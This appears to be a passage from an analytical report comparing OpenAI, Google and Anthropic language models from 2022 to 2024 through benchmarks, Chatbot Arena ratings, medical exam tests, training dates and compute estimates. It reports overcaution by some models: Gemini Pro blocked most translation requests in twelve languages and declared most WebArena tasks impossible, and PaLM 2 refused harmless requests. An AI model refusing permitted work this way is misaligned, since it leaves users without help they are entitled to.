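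Google also ran GPT-4 through the procedure, which gives two fair comparisons in addition to the ordinary 5-shot scores. Klu, an AI software company, lists the 5-shot scores side by side in a table.

| How the models answered MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, as each company reported it | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| One answer without reasoning, in Google's comparison | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 32 reasoned answers with the fallback, in Google's comparison | 90.0 | 87.3 |

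On MMLU, GPT-4 was either 2.7 points ahead of Gemini Ultra or level with it when each model gave a single answer, depending on how the models were prompted. Gemini Ultra was 2.7 points ahead when both had 32 attempts. Google's web page compared Ultra's score from 32 attempts with GPT-4's score from one, which showed a lead of 3.6 points instead of 2.7.

The choice of procedure mattered more, because it decided which model came first. Within a week, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 90.10% on MMLU with a more elaborate prompting method, against Ultra's 90.04%. The method chose solved examples similar to each question and took a vote over many reasoned answers. The difference between the two scores is eight or nine questions out of about 14,000. The result shows that a model OpenAI had released nine months earlier could score 90%, but not that it was better than Ultra, since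 nobody had tried the same method on Ultra.

Ultra was also close to the original GPT-4 on other tests, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 Turbo by the time Google announced Ultra. The table combines Klu's figures with scores for several versions of GPT-4 from *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a Chinese family of models.

| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
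|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| MATH | 52.9 | 53.2 | 64.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 83.1 | 83.6 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 74.4 | 83.7 |

Ultra beat the March model on four of these five tests, but by a wide margin only on HumanEval. Ultra's GSM8K score came from a vote over 32 answers. Google wrote that GPT-4's 92% came from the same technique, but OpenAI's report mentions only giving the model five examples and having it write out its reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo beat Ultra on all five tests, by 11 points on MATH and 9 on HumanEval. Those margins are uncertain because GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied widely with the setup. Zheng and colleagues measured only 25.3% on MATH for the same version.

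Google's researchers acknowledged that such scores can change easily. On HellaSwag, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. After the researchers trained Ultra for another hundred steps on web pages connected with HellaSwag's practice questions, its score with one example rose to 96.0%, compared with the 92.3% they measured for GPT-4. They also tested the models on 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions, because the models were less likely to have seen these in training. Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of about three problems.

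### An outside test of Gemini Pro

Google released Gemini Pro to the public in December 2023 but did not release Ultra until February 2024. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested Gemini Pro and OpenAI's models in December, using identical prompts. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, also consulted the Gemini team and adopted some of its recommended prompts where these helped every model.

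| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5-shot) | 65.2 | 67.8 | 80.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.5 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 78.0 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | 59.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 14.9 |

Gemini Pro was slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of these tests and well behind it in programming. GPT-4 Turbo was 15 to 17 points ahead of Gemini Pro on the first four. So at the end of 2023, the best publicly available Gemini model roughly matched OpenAI's cheaper model, while Google's unreleased one roughly matched the original GPT-4.

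Some of Gemini Pro's weaknesses had more to do with tuning than with knowledge. On multiple-choice questions it picked the last option, D, far too often, which Akter and colleagues took to mean that Google had not tuned it much for that format. On WebArena, when the prompt mentioned that a task might be impossible, it declared more than 80% of the tasks impossible, when only 4.4% were. Its score of 59.8% on HumanEval was much lower than the one Google had reported, which the researchers thought might be due to different prompts.

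Gemini Pro did best at translation. In the eight languages where it usually gave an answer, it averaged 53.3 on the standard scale, compared with 52.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, and it beat both in five of them. In the other twelve languages it blocked more than half of the requests, which lowered its average over all twenty to 21.7, compared with 48.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. In a small comparison in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), Gemini was also better than GPT-4 at translating English idioms into Chinese.

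Gemini Pro cost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo cost ten times as much for input and fifteen times as much for output. Google priced Pro to compete with GPT-3.5 Turbo and built Ultra to compete with GPT-4, but Akter and colleagues could not test Ultra in 2023.

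## Blind votes and side-by-side use by people

Most benchmarks leave out open-ended requests. The largest body of evidence on them from 2023 comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compared chatbots without knowing which was which. OpenAI's models led its ratings all year, but Anthropic's first Claude was close behind GPT-4 and ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's PaLM 2 did badly.

### How the arena turned votes into ratings

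LMSYS, a research group with members at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities, opened the Chatbot Arena site in April 2023. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one, calling it a tie or marking both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

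Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced the site, adopted the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often A will beat B:

expected share of wins for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A 50-point lead gives about 57%, and a 230-point lead gives about 79%.

After each battle, a model's rating changes by *K* × (result − expected share), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. If *K* is 10, a model with an expected share of 57% gains 4.3 points for a win and drops 5.7 for a loss. These ratings depend on the order of the battles, so LMSYS shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve but fits all the votes at once.

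Only the differences between ratings mean anything. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) points out that you couldn't tell from GPT-4's rating whether the model made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

### The ratings from May 2023 to March 2024

The companies' own models entered the ratings in May 2023. The first three columns of figures come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) and *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023). The figures in the last column come from applying the formula to the May 22 ratings. Vicuna is a small open model that LMSYS made.

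| Model | May 8 | May 22 | June 19 | GPT-4's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1274 | 1225 | 1227 | – |
| Claude (first version) | 1224 | 1195 | 1178 | 54% |
| Claude Instant | – | 1153 | 1156 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1155 | 1143 | 1130 | 62% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1083 | 1054 | 1061 | 73% |
| PaLM 2 (chat version) | – | 1042 | 1038 | 74% |

GPT-4 led Claude by 50 points, then 30, then 49, so its expected share of the votes between them was 54% to 57%. Claude's expected share against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, was 57% to 60%, a small but consistent preference for Claude. PaLM 2's expected share against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 36%.

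These early ratings were unstable. GPT-4 dropped 49 points in two weeks, although OpenAI did not update the model until late June. By May 8, GPT-4 and Claude had met in only 66 battles that did not end in a tie, and Claude had won 32. Chance alone typically shifts a win rate based on so few battles by six percentage points, so either model could have been modestly ahead.

Leads also look smaller in expected shares than in win rates that exclude ties. GPT-4 won 79% of its non-tied battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their ratings on May 8 implied an expected share of 66%. Ties can explain much of the difference. If 40% of the battles had been ties, each counted as half a win, a model that won 79% of the rest would have had a total share of 67%.

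LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported ratings of 1217 for GPT-4 Turbo, 1118 for Claude 2.1 and 1112 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in December 2023. GPT-4 Turbo's expected share against Claude 2.1 was therefore 64%, a wider lead than GPT-4 had held over the first Claude. The same update listed the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. That 49-point gap was as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude in June. LMSYS could not explain the difference between the two versions. Voters may have liked the older version better, or the mix of voters and opponents may have changed after the older version left the arena.

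In January 2024 Google's Bard, which by then ran on a new version of Gemini Pro, entered the ranking in second place, behind GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of both older versions of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024). But Bard had only about 3,000 votes, while the GPT-4 models had up to 30,000. Bard could also search the internet. Gemini Pro without that access ranked ninth, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* (2024). The two entries may have differed in other ways, including the version of the model, so web access may not explain the whole seven-place gap. Bard's ranking is good evidence that people liked Google's chatbot about as much as GPT-4, but weak evidence that the model inside it was as capable.

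OpenAI kept first place until late March 2024. Claude 3 Opus then became the first rival to displace GPT-4, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*.

### What voters rewarded

People can vote for an answer they like even when it is wrong. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers trained models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated these models highly because their answers had ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, even though they were less factual. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) likewise found that ratings by people and by other models did not reflect differences in ability that showed up on benchmarks.

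This may have helped Vicuna, which LMSYS had trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna ranked just above PaLM 2 in May, although PaLM 2 won 53% of the battles between the two. PaLM 2 was rated lower because it lost too often to other, weaker chatbots.

Many of those losses came from refusals. LMSYS roughly estimated that PaLM 2 lost 20.9% of its battles by declining to answer. It turned down harmless requests, such as pretending to be a Linux terminal, and tended not to answer questions in languages other than English. LMSYS acknowledged that casual users are more likely to vote against a refusal than a subtle mistake. If PaLM 2 had answered and won half of the battles it lost this way, its share of wins would have risen by about ten percentage points, worth roughly 70 rating points near the middle of the scale. That would have put it above Vicuna but still below GPT-3.5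 Turbo.

The arena tested PaLM 2 only as chat-bison, the chat version that Google sold to developers. Google's best benchmark scores came from a larger version that developers could not use. PaLM 2's arena rating is therefore fair evidence about what Google was selling in May 2023, but little evidence about Google's best model.

Easy questions made GPT-4's lead look smaller. Chiang and colleagues compared it with Meta's Llama 2 on 30 questions from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Under the rating formula, those results would mean leads of almost 590 points and 23 points. With 30 questions, a single different verdict would move the larger figure by more than 100 points, but the difference between the topics is far too large to be due to chance. People who asked mostly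 about films would see almost no difference between models that differ greatly in programming ability.

Another problem is that ordinary visitors often cannot tell which answer to a hard question is right. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students check the facts in a sample of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models. Arena users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, not far below the 79% to 90% agreement between the experts themselves. But in the battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo, users preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. Users had missed mistakes by the weaker model, so the arena probably understated GPT-4's lead in accuracy.

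The arena also provides no direct evidence about 2022. Voting began on April 24, 2023, and the early rankings do not include text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, PaLM or LaMDA.

### The dispute over the rankings in 2025

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the arena had come to favor large companies. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Scores depend partly on luck, so publishing only the highest makes a model look better than it is. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. OpenAI and Google had also each received about a fifth of the arena's data, which they could use to train models to please its voters. In an experiment, adding more arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from arena questions.

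The organizers disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that they had published this policy in March 2024. By their calculation, picking the best of 50 versions added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. They also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions, with a model instead of human voters judging the answers. They promised to label some new scores "provisional".

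Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the arena. The dispute barely affects the ratings from May 2023, because Singh and colleagues audited the period from January 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first Claude before the arena opened, so they could not have trained those models on its votes or chosen the versions that scored best there. The criticism casts more doubt on Bard's second place, because it falls within the audited period and rested on few votes.

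### Side-by-side tests with known answers

Doctors and medical students ran many of the side-by-side tests in 2023, often by pasting exam questions into the public chatbots. These tests measure what an ordinary user could get from each chatbot. Style matters less than it does in the arena because the answers are either right or wrong.

In October 2023, Abbas, Rehman and Rehman tested models on sample questions from US exams for medical students (*Comparing the Performance of Popular Large Language Models*, 2024). Wu, Koo and colleagues used harder questions for kidney specialists (*A Comparative Study of Open-Source Large Language Models, GPT-4 and Claude 2*, 2023). *Advancing Medical Education* covers board-style questions on the ear, nose and throat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

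| Subject | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-student exams | 163 | 100 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 75.5 |
| Kidney medicine | 858 | 73.3 | – | 54.4 | – |
| Ear, nose and throat | Over 1,000 | 78.7 | 55.3 | – | 61.7 |

GPT-4 was at least 15 points ahead of every rival in all three. Its perfect score on the student exams is somewhat suspect because the questions were freely available online and could have been in its training data. The other three models' scores on that exam did not differ significantly from one another. Claude beat GPT-3.5 by four questions. Bard beat GPT-3.5 on the ear, nose and throat questions, but *Advancing Medical Education* cites an earlier neurosurgery test in which Bard scored 44.2% and ChatGPT 62.4%.

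The kidney questions show a much larger gap between GPT-4 and Claude than the votes do. Random guessing would have scored 23.8%, so GPT-4 beat chance by about 50 points and Claude 2 by about 31. On MMLU the two models were only four to eight points apart, depending on the test setup. The kidney questions cover only one specialty, and Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5, but the result fits the evidence that GPT-4's advantage grew as questions got harder.

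Some of these comparisons were too small to show which model was better. Armitage (2023), in *Three AIs sit the GP SelfTest*, gave 15 questions for family doctors to GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2, which got 13, 12 and 11 right. If GPT-4 had got one more question wrong and Claude 2 one more right, all three would have tied.

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and a Cohere model to open-ended requests, up to 100 from each of seven collections. Two groups of paid workers and two AI models rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. GPT-4 had the highest average in 16 of the 28 comparisons, one for each collection and set of judges. Claude was rated the easiest to understand and the least harmful, often by a narrow margin.

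The two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude, were also contestants. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that both gave their own answers higher win rates than human judges did, although there was too little data to establish a bias. Even so, the result agrees with the arena's. GPT-4 was the best overall, and Claude was close enough to beat it on some qualities.

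### Why user numbers do not measure the gap

About 100 million people signed up for ChatGPT within two months of its launch. That figure doesn't measure a capability gap, because people were choosing among products they had heard of and could access, and few had compared the models. In late 2023 the free ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 cost $20 a month, as Armitage noted. Free users therefore added to OpenAI's user numbers without using its best model. GPT-3.5 had ranked below the first Claude in blind votes since May.

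User numbers are no better for working out a lead time, since they depend on when a company made its model public. Partner companies had Claude months before ordinary users could sign up, so dating Anthropic's progress by Claude's public audience would place it months late. Audiences also respond slowly when a model improves. Bard was not widely used when it reached second place in the arena. Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* attributed this low use to Bard's late arrival, limited promotion and weaker performance before the upgrade.

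## What insiders, internal dates and training compute show

All three labs finished language models months before the public could use them, so release dates are a poor guide to what each lab had at a given time. The table compares when each model was finished with when the public first got access. Google did not say when it finished LaMDA or PaLM, so the table gives the date it first described each one.

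| Model | Finished | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | By May 18, 2021 | August 2022, to small groups | At least 15 months |
| GPT-3.5's base model | Early 2022 | March 15, 2022 | Under 3 months |
| PaLM | By April 4, 2022 | By April 6, 2023, in Bard | About a year |
| First version of Claude | Spring 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 9 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |

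### OpenAI had GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. So when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it had already had a much stronger model for three or four months.

OpenAI had some reason to emphasize the early date, because a long wait before release made its safety testing look thorough. But the date is probably reliable. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that August to look for dangerous flaws, and some of the more than 50 people who took part could have contradicted a false date.

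In August 2022 OpenAI's model had most of the released GPT-4's ability to pass exams, but probably not all of its reliability. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had spent six months tuning GPT-4, partly with lessons from ChatGPT. This tuning did little for exam scores, which came mainly from the base model, but it mattered more for accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large gap appeared after RLHF.

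In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it had rebuilt its training software over two years and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure. It had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of this system, and then fixed the bugs it found. The best model that customers could buy for most of 2022 was therefore partly a test of the system OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

One result of this work was that OpenAI could predict how well GPT-4 would turn out. It measured the *loss*, or prediction error, of much smaller models and fitted a curve to the results:

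L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A lab that can do this takes much less risk when it pays for an expensive training run.

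DeepMind and Anthropic also understood these curves. DeepMind had relied on similar ones when it designed Chinchilla. Several of Anthropic's founders had developed such scaling laws in 2019 and then led the work on GPT-3, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). OpenAI may still have been better at applying scaling laws.

### Anthropic's delayed release of Claude

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on March 8, 2023, six days before it released Claude. In it, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That spring was five to eight months before ChatGPT came out.

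Anthropic said it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It generally did not publish capabilities research and was careful about demonstrating its most capable systems. It began to release Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. Anthropic was implying that Claude had been better than anything the public could use in the spring of 2022, since releasing a weaker model would not have sped up anyone else's progress.

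Anthropic knew how capable Claude was, but it was about to start selling it, and saying it had delayed the release on principle would sound better than saying it had started late. It gave no test scores for the 2022 version. The claim is also harder to believe because OpenAI had released text-davinci-002 on March 15, 2022, and Claude had to beat that model to be ahead of the public state of the art that spring.

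Stanford's HELM study is the nearest thing to a check. It tested a research model that Anthropic had built at around the same time as the first Claude. That model was behind text-davinci-002 on MMLU and far behind it on GSM8K. If the first Claude was closely related to the research model, it was probably not ahead on exams, although it could still have been better at conversation. If it was a larger and newer model, HELM's results reveal little about it. Claude 1.3's scores also reveal little about the first Claude, because Anthropic had another year to improve the model before outsiders tested that version.

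Anthropic may also have preferred not to come first. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a critic's claim that in the company's early years, its leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. This is a hostile account of what people understood, not a published policy, but it fits Anthropic's own explanation. A company with such a policy would release its models after OpenAI's even if they were just as good.

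There is good evidence that Anthropic had a working assistant in the first half of 2022, since it published a paper about one that April. It is still unknown whether the assistant was as good as GPT-3.5.

### Google's reasons for holding back LaMDA

People inside Google were using LaMDA well before ChatGPT came out. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google employee, claimed that LaMDA could think and feel like a child of seven to nine. Fortune (2022) reported that Google put him on leave and fired him in July for breaking its security rules. His claim suggests that LaMDA could hold a convincing conversation, but it is not evidence that LaMDA had feelings, and not much evidence of its skill at other tasks.

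At a Google company meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while", according to Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. He said Google had so far used its language models mostly "under the covers", inside other products.

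The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that Google worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that Dean and Pichai also told staff that Google had similar capabilities. All three articles rely on CNBC's report of the meeting, so they don't corroborate one another. But the explanation is consistent with Google's public statements. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president, on the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that came with the technology.

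OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it had the fault that worried Google. In its launch announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that this was hard to fix. Google had far more to lose, because billions of people relied on its search engine for correct information. On this point, the companies differed in how much risk they would accept, but not necessarily in how accurate their models were.

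The claim about similar capabilities deserves more suspicion. Dean and Pichai could see all of Google's models, but they were reassuring worried employees and had reason to describe Google's position favorably. If they meant LaMDA alone, the claim was wrong for some tasks, such as mathematics, where LaMDA was far behind text-davinci-002. If they meant all of Google's models, including PaLM, it was much closer to the truth.

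DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave a similar account. He told NZZ, a Swiss newspaper, that users' reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him, but that he was already familiar with such systems. He had an obvious motive to play down a competitor's success, but DeepMind had indeed published its work on such a system, the chatbot Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that he planned to release Sparrow more widely that year.

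### What Google's leaders said later

Pichai has since given two reasons for the delay: Google was more cautious than OpenAI, and its chatbot was not good enough. Only the second would be a gap in what Google could build.

At a conference in October 2025, Pichai credited OpenAI with releasing its chatbot first and said Google would probably have launched its own "a few months down the line". According to NDTV, he said Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and had not reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. In an April 2026 podcast interview reported by PPC Land, he said Google had "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT", in the form of LaMDA. He added that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google's standards were perhaps higher.

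The remark about toxicity is an admission that Google's tuning was unfinished. It may have been behind OpenAI's, because by then OpenAI had spent almost two years improving its tuned models using requests from paying customers. But Pichai did not directly compare LaMDA with ChatGPT, and Google had never let the public use LaMDA without tight restrictions, so nobody knows how large the difference was.

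Pichai also said in the 2026 interview that the more important warning came from programming, where engineers using OpenAI's models to write code could see the improvement between versions more clearly than people who used them only for language. The remark is useful because it doesn't flatter Google. It also fits the test results, in which OpenAI's 2022 models were far ahead of PaLM only in programming.

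As chief executive, Pichai knew what Google had and took part in the decision to hold it back. He also has more to gain than anyone if people believe that Google could have released a ChatGPT but held back out of responsibility. His estimate of "a few months" can't be checked against what happened, because Google released Bard 111 days after ChatGPT but only after declaring an internal emergency, which *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes as a "code red".

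Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter. In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, he said that Google "for sure messed up". Google had invented the transformer, the design on which all of these language models are based, in 2017, but Brin said it had not taken the invention seriously enough. He said it had also invested too little in computing power to train larger models, and was "too scared" to show chatbots to people because they "say dumb things". Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) has the full transcript.

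Brin's account is more credible than Pichai's in one way, because he blames the company instead of praising its standards. But Kahn and colleagues note that he had stepped back from daily work at Google in 2019, so he may know some of this secondhand. He also risked little by admitting early mistakes, because by December 2025 Google's models were competing with the best and the admission made the recovery look better.

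Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". ITPro quotes him as saying, "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA." Microsoft competes with Google, so he has no commercial reason to praise LaMDA. But he and his colleagues wanted to launch it, and people tend to think well of their own unreleased projects.

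Google's actions in spring 2023 are better evidence than any of these recollections. It launched Bard on March 21 with a reduced version of LaMDA, and by April 6 it had switched Bard to the larger PaLM, according to Fortune (2023). To be swapped in within 16 days, PaLM must have been fairly close to ready when Bard launched. Google may have used one of PaLM's smaller versions, but it clearly could have released something better than the first Bard.

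### How much compute each lab used

The training compute of a large language model is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3, 3,640 petaflop/s-days, equals about 3.1 × 10^23 operations.

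OpenAI refused to publish GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety. Its rivals became secretive too, so the figures for the later models are estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI.

| Model | Lab | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 0.31 | Published by OpenAI |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 0.59 | Calculated from published size and text |
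| PaLM | Google | 2.5 | Calculated from published size and text |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | About 2.6 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | About 3.9 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| PaLM 2 | Google | About 7.3 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | About 21 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | About 50 | Epoch AI's estimate |

Any of these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. The figure for PaLM 2 comes from applying the formula above to a model size and an amount of training text that leaked to the press. Epoch AI based its estimate for Gemini Ultra partly on guesses about Google's hardware and partly on the model's test scores, so the estimate is poor evidence of how compute affects scores.

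GPT-3.5 and PaLM probably used similar amounts of training compute, though the estimates are too uncertain to confirm the near-tie in the table. GPT-4 used about eight times as much as either. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is twice the true figure, GPT-4 still used about four times as much as PaLM. OpenAI and Google finished these two models within months of each other, and the large difference in compute probably explains much of GPT-4's lead.

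How good a model is also depends on how its training compute is divided between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla used less than a quarter of PaLM's compute and came within two points of it on MMLU, because DeepMind trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Google trained PaLM on fewer than 1.5. With Chinchilla's proportions, Google could have spent PaLM's compute on a model of about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens, which would probably have been better and would certainly have been cheaper to run. DeepMind published this finding only six days before Google announced PaLM, which was too late to change a model of that size.

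The choice of training text also matters, as Minerva's gains in mathematics showed. Claude 2 came within four to eight points of GPT-4 on MMLU with perhaps a fifth of the compute. Brin told the Stanford audience that over the last decade or so, better algorithms had contributed more to AI than additional compute had, and that people notice compute because they can see the data centers. Labs with equal compute can therefore produce quite different models, and a lab with less can sometimes keep up.

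Google almost certainly had the resources for a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2022. By April of that year it had trained a model with eight times the compute of GPT-3. In the same talk, Brin said that Google had been making its own AI chips for about twelve years and that very few companies had data centers on its scale. His complaint that Google underinvested therefore suggests that it had the machines, or could have bought them, and used its resources for other things.

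Anthropic was about a year old when it trained the first Claude, and it had far less money and data center capacity than Google. Its founders knew how to train large models, but the company may not have been able to afford a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2022.

### Whether rivals lacked the models or held them back

With GPT-3.5, OpenAI led Google mostly in what it released. Google announced PaLM 20 days after OpenAI released code-davinci-002, and the two models were about equal on exams and everyday reasoning, but Google didn't release PaLM for about a year. Google was behind in ability at programming, where it had no model as good as OpenAI's. It also had no assistant that it considered fit for the public, partly because its tuning was behind and partly because it was cautious. Anthropic had an assistant too, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it was as good as GPT-3.5.

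But neither rival appears to have had anything like GPT-4. Pichai, Brin, Hassabis and Suleyman would all have gained from saying that Google had a model as good as GPT-4 in 2022, but none of them did so in these accounts. They spoke of LaMDA, or of systems like ChatGPT. Anthropic compared its first Claude only with the public state of the art, which excluded GPT-4 because it was still secret.

Google's and Anthropic's releases after GPT-4 also suggest that neither lab was holding back a stronger model. In April 2023, during its code red, Google had good reason to use its best model, and it put PaLM into Bard. PaLM 2 followed in May and was still behind GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, which were also behind. Either lab could have had a stronger model that was too expensive to run or not yet safe to release, but it would be odd for both to keep one hidden while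 losing customers to OpenAI.

So with GPT-4, OpenAI was ahead in the models it had built. Google was behind partly because of how much it chose to spend on training in 2021 and 2022, and it could not have closed the gap by releasing more in 2023.

The public could not see this lead between August 2022 and March 2023 because OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-4. People who compared GPT-3.5 with PaLM during that time were comparing OpenAI's second-best model with one of Google's best.

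## How to turn a gap in scores into months of lead

GPT-4 was four to eight points ahead of Claude 2 on MMLU, but that gap alone doesn't show how many months Anthropic needed to catch up. To work that out, choose a score *s* and compare the dates on which the two labs first reached it:

lead of lab A over lab B at score *s* = t_B(*s*) − t_A(*s*)

Here t_A(*s*) is the first date on which lab A had a model that scored at least *s*, and t_B(*s*) is the same date for lab B. A negative result means that lab B reached that score first. The lead can differ from score to score, so "OpenAI was a year ahead" is incomplete unless it specifies the score.

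A model's date can be the end of its training, the publication of its paper or its public release. The end of training is best for judging what a lab could build, but labs rarely announce it. A paper proves only that the lab had the model by then, and a release date shows only when customers could use it. Using different kinds of date for different models can easily give the wrong lead, because several models were released most of a year after their training ended.

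### MMLU as an example

The dates in this table are when each model, or the paper reporting its score, became public.

| MMLU score | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Lead over Google | Lead over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | code-davinci-002, March 15, 2022 | Gopher, December 8, 2021 | Unknown | −97 days | Unknown |
| 69 | code-davinci-002, March 15, 2022 | PaLM, April 4, 2022 | Unknown | 20 days | Unknown |
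| 78 | GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | PaLM 2, May 10, 2023 | Claude 2, July 11, 2023 | 57 days | 119 days |
| 86 | GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 6, 2023, or a later model | Claude 3 Opus, March 4, 2024 | 267 days or more | 356 days |

OpenAI and Google reached 69% within three weeks of each other. That is too close to tell which was first, because nobody outside the labs knows exactly when either model finished training. Google reached 60% about three months before OpenAI.

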